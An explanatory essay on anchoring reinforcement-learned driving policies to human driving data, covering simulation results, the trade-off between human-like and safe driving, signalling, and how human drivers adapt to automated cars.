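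Tests with vehicles that react give some idea of how much this matters. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other people's paths most often. In human replay, the at-fault rate in these scenes was 4.9 per cent without an anchor and between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent with an anchor fitted to at least 30 minutes of driving. With IDM vehicles, which react, the rate was 3.8 per cent without an anchor, 2.8 per cent with an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving and 3.6 per cent with one fitted to three hours. Each figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so the benefit is less clear when the other vehicles react. SMART's at-fault rate in the same scenes under human replay was 2.7 per cent, no worse than most anchored policies.

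The policies also used human data beyond the half hour of driving. They practised in up to 50,000 scenes, equivalent to 125 hours of traffic, whose maps, starting positions and destinations came from recordings. When the researchers used only ten such scenes, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused a collision in 14 per cent of tests. A little human driving helps a lot only if the policy can practise in many realistic places.

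All of these results come from simulation. These policies have not yet shared a road with people, and the researchers leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

### Earlier anchors

The method grew out of a smaller experiment by Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They also used 30 minutes of human driving, but a slower simulator limited them to 200 training scenes. In new scenes with replayed recordings of people, their anchor reduced the collision rate from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent, but the car left the road more often, 9.3 per cent of the time, up from 7.0.

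Faults in the anchor partly explain the second result. The researchers inferred the steering and acceleration behind each recorded movement, and replaying these inferred actions took cars off the road more than 12 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning corrected many of these mistakes, but the policy still copied some, and it copied more as the researchers increased λ.

*SPACeR* uses a much larger anchor, a traffic model trained on many recordings. The anchor receives information about the whole scene, while each simulated driver receives only what is nearby. Besides applying the KL penalty, training rewards drivers for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability, though most of the improvement came from the penalty. The resulting policy is about 50 times smaller than the anchor and runs about ten times faster, which suits its intended use as simulated traffic for testing other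 cars. Anchors of quite different quality produced similarly realistic policies, so the anchor seems to guide the policy without determining how well it performs.

### The case for fitting in

Drivers rely on predicting one another. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging and crossing junctions as quick negotiations, in which people communicate by moving, signalling or honking. Someone who drives too cautiously or too aggressively for the situation can be misunderstood or annoy others. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo says its more assertive driving is meant to help its cars blend in and be more predictable.

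People also question familiar driving less. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader asks why the cars often slow to 10 miles an hour on one stretch of Market Street "for no apparent reason". There may be a good reason, but a driver behind the car can't tell what it is. By contrast, Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024) describes a passenger, Dan Avedikian, whose robotaxi signalled a left turn and then didn't make it. He shrugged it off because human drivers do the same.

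His reaction also shows a weakness in this argument, which is that people ask fewer questions about familiar driving whether or not it is safe. A false signal could lead an oncoming driver to pull out, so it was worse driving than many manoeuvres that would have alarmed him.

The strongest support for conformity is therefore the drop in collisions, especially where road users interact. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's training scenes, the unanchored policy collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time when its path crossed at least one other. The anchored policy's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than when it drove among copies of itself, however many paths crossed.

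### Bad habits and lost improvements

An anchor also pulls a policy toward things people do but shouldn't. In the medical study of American stop signs, drivers came to a full stop on 38 per cent of approaches. Suppose engineers fitted an anchor to those drivers and then trained a policy that came to a full stop 99 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the anchor would be about 2.2, more than that of the policy that pushes first through the narrow gap nine times in ten. The formula treats a departure from human driving the same way whether it makes the car more law-abiding or more reckless.

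Engineers can train a policy on better drivers, as Cornelisse and colleagues did by using only the expert drivers of Waymo's cars. But the policy then drives like a careful professional, whose full stop may surprise the driver behind. "Human-like" can mean driving as most people do, as competent people do, or as people do in a particular place, and these often conflict. Bindley reported that in September 2025 a San Francisco driver watched two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. Changing lanes is ordinary human behaviour, so recordings from the whole city might not reveal that people avoid it in that tunnel.

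The most human-like policy was not the safest, either. On the realism measure that Cornelisse and colleagues used, SMART scored 0.755, the anchored policy 0.725 and the unanchored one 0.680. Yet SMART caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy. This is partly because the measure compares simulated driving with what the recorded drivers did. *SPACeR* describes a car that safely drives straight on but loses points because the recorded driver turned into a car park. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to leave the road, a policy can even score higher by leaving the road too.

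An anchor could also suppress real improvements. A manoeuvre might be better than anything people usually do, yet the anchor might give it a probability of one in a thousand. The size of the penalty depends on how often the policy uses the manoeuvre and on the order in which the formula compares the two sets of probabilities, which *SPACeR* reverses by swapping τ and π.

| How often the policy uses the new manoeuvre | D as Cornelisse and colleagues calculate it | D as *SPACeR* calculates it |
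|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 90% of the time | 2.3 | 5.9 |

Both versions discourage a new habit much more than an occasional novelty, and *SPACeR*'s is stricter about both. A policy will adopt the manoeuvre as a habit only if the reward for it is large. The reward for some of the best improvements might be too small. Leaving a little more room beside parked cars, for example, may prevent a collision only once in many thousands of trips, so it adds very little to the average reward. An anchor would probably also have discouraged the cornering lines that Gran Turismo Sophy found and the champions had never considered.

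Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that a policy anchored to human driving can still depart from it when the benefit is large. They trained a policy on human driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination in 42 per cent of scenes. They then trained it by self-play on maps of Singapore, still anchored to Boston driving, and its success rate rose to between 87 and 94 per cent.

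In the opposite direction, the policy trained in Singapore kept left on a Boston road and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After practice on Boston maps, it kept right, so the anchor had not prevented it from adapting to the new city. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore without an anchor succeeded nearly every time but drove less like a person, so the anchor may have slightly reduced the success rate. Wang and colleagues also warn that maps reveal little about local customs, which are what a visitor would most need to learn.

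### Conforming where others are watching

A car could follow human habits closely where others have to predict what it will do, and depart from them elsewhere. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's results give this some support, because the anchor helped most where vehicles' paths crossed, and more than 70 per cent of the recorded trajectories crossed no other vehicle's path.

Engineers could do this by varying λ. The network in the 2026 study already receives λ as an input, although the researchers kept its value fixed. With reward conditioning, engineers could train one policy with many values of λ and then use a high value near other road users and a low one on an empty road. The researchers haven't tested this, and a sudden change in driving style when another car appears could itself be confusing.

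The late lane change suggests that learned drivers might need to drive like people only where other drivers have to predict what they will do. If a car is following in the right-hand lane, its driver needs early warning of the lane change, so the policy should change lanes when a person would. If the lane is empty for 200 metres, only the passenger is likely to be surprised, and a screen showing the coming turn may be enough. Route choice is an even clearer case, because no other driver needs to predict it, though it may irritate a passenger. A reader told Axios that Waymos sometimes take a route more than a mile longer than necessary.

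### Signalling what comes next

People would find unfamiliar driving easier to cope with if the car announced it. The need is clear at junctions, where people often look at the other driver to judge what will happen. *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026), the City of San Antonio's guide for residents, points out that a driverless car has nobody to make eye contact with.

The policy in the 2026 study can't learn signalling from the human anchor, because the recordings include positions, sizes and speeds but not indicators, and the policy controls only the car's movement. It can learn to communicate by moving as people do, such as by slowing early to show that it will give way. People respond to such differences. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which drivers behaved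 significantly differently toward automated cars that gave way, refused to give way or adjusted to them.

Engineers would have to add the indicator separately and make sure it matched what the car then did. Otherwise, more cars would signal turns they don't make.

### Do people get used to it?

Another approach is to introduce a new driving style gradually and let people learn it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to repeatedly meeting a pushy automated car. The car's reward was highest when the human driver slowed down without a collision, so it tended to move into the person's path. Ten people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, while 45 others watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass. Everyone met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection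 and at a roundabout.

At first people often yielded to the automated car, but by the end the online participants passed it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The people in the simulator also got further along the road than in their first encounters. They had practised without the automated car until they drove at an expert level, so the change was probably not just due to growing skill with the controls.

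So people adapt within a few dozen encounters, but not necessarily in the way a designer hopes. These drivers learned to beat the car, which is reasonable, since they lost points by yielding to it. If its driving style had also helped them, they might have learned to cooperate with it. They were also in no physical danger, and a person in real traffic might keep yielding to a car that seems likely to crash rather than give way.

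People also change their driving just because they believe a car is automated. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 people drove on a quiet Dutch road and met a test car that a professional drove in a similar way each time. In some runs, the car had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

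When the car looked automated, participants said they would pull out in front of it with a smaller gap, and they moved back in closer to it after overtaking. Those who had heard positive things about the automation interacted with the car even more closely. People could therefore treat an anchored policy differently from a human driver even if it drove exactly like one. Public information also needs care, because reassuring people about automated cars may encourage them to take more risks near those cars.

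Other findings are less consistent. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of the same Waymo recordings. One found that people leave shorter time gaps behind automated cars than behind human drivers, while another found that they leave longer ones. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a dispute about whether people's response depends on how the cars drive or on how much people trust the technology.

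Individual drivers also respond differently to automated cars. In a simulator experiment, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* found significant changes in the behavior of more than 90 per cent of participants, though the changes varied from person to person. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, questioned 36 drivers and found that aggressive and moderate ones felt more anxious around automated cars and were more likely to behave aggressively toward them. A driving style might therefore provoke some drivers even if calm ones soon accept it.

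The way people adapt to automated cars can affect traffic on a whole road. Reddy and colleagues modelled traffic at a T-junction, using data from two of the three groups in a driving-simulator experiment with 114 participants. When the model left out this adaptation, it underestimated delays for vehicles on the minor road by up to 75 per cent. A company that tests a new driving style against drivers with fixed habits could therefore misjudge its effects, even if it has modelled those habits perfectly.

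None of these experiments introduced a style in stages, and most observed people for a single session. Even *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which studied people using the automation themselves, covered only five drives, a day or two apart. A gradual introduction would at least let a company see whether people are learning to cooperate with its cars or to exploit them. But if the company changes the style with every software update, people may never have time to learn it.

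### Changing the rule openly

Sometimes it is better to change what everyone expects. If rolling slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction is acceptable, a city can replace the sign with a give-way sign. Drivers, police officers and engineers would then all work from the same rule. Training cars to stay close to the driving of people who ignore the stop sign would produce much the same behaviour, but nobody would have decided that it was acceptable.

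Automated cars could make such changes easier, because a regulator can check one fleet's compliance and order a repair. Templeton, a supporter of the technology, goes further in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, saying that officials can go to a company, "give them a rule, and the robots will just obey it". This is too optimistic, since Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had corrected the problem.

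A published rule can also make driving predictable when it isn't human-like. A regulator could require driverless cars to be in the correct lane at least five seconds before a turn whenever another vehicle is close behind in that lane, and set no timing requirement otherwise. The driver behind would then know what to expect, even if the car's timing on an empty street were unlike any human driver's.
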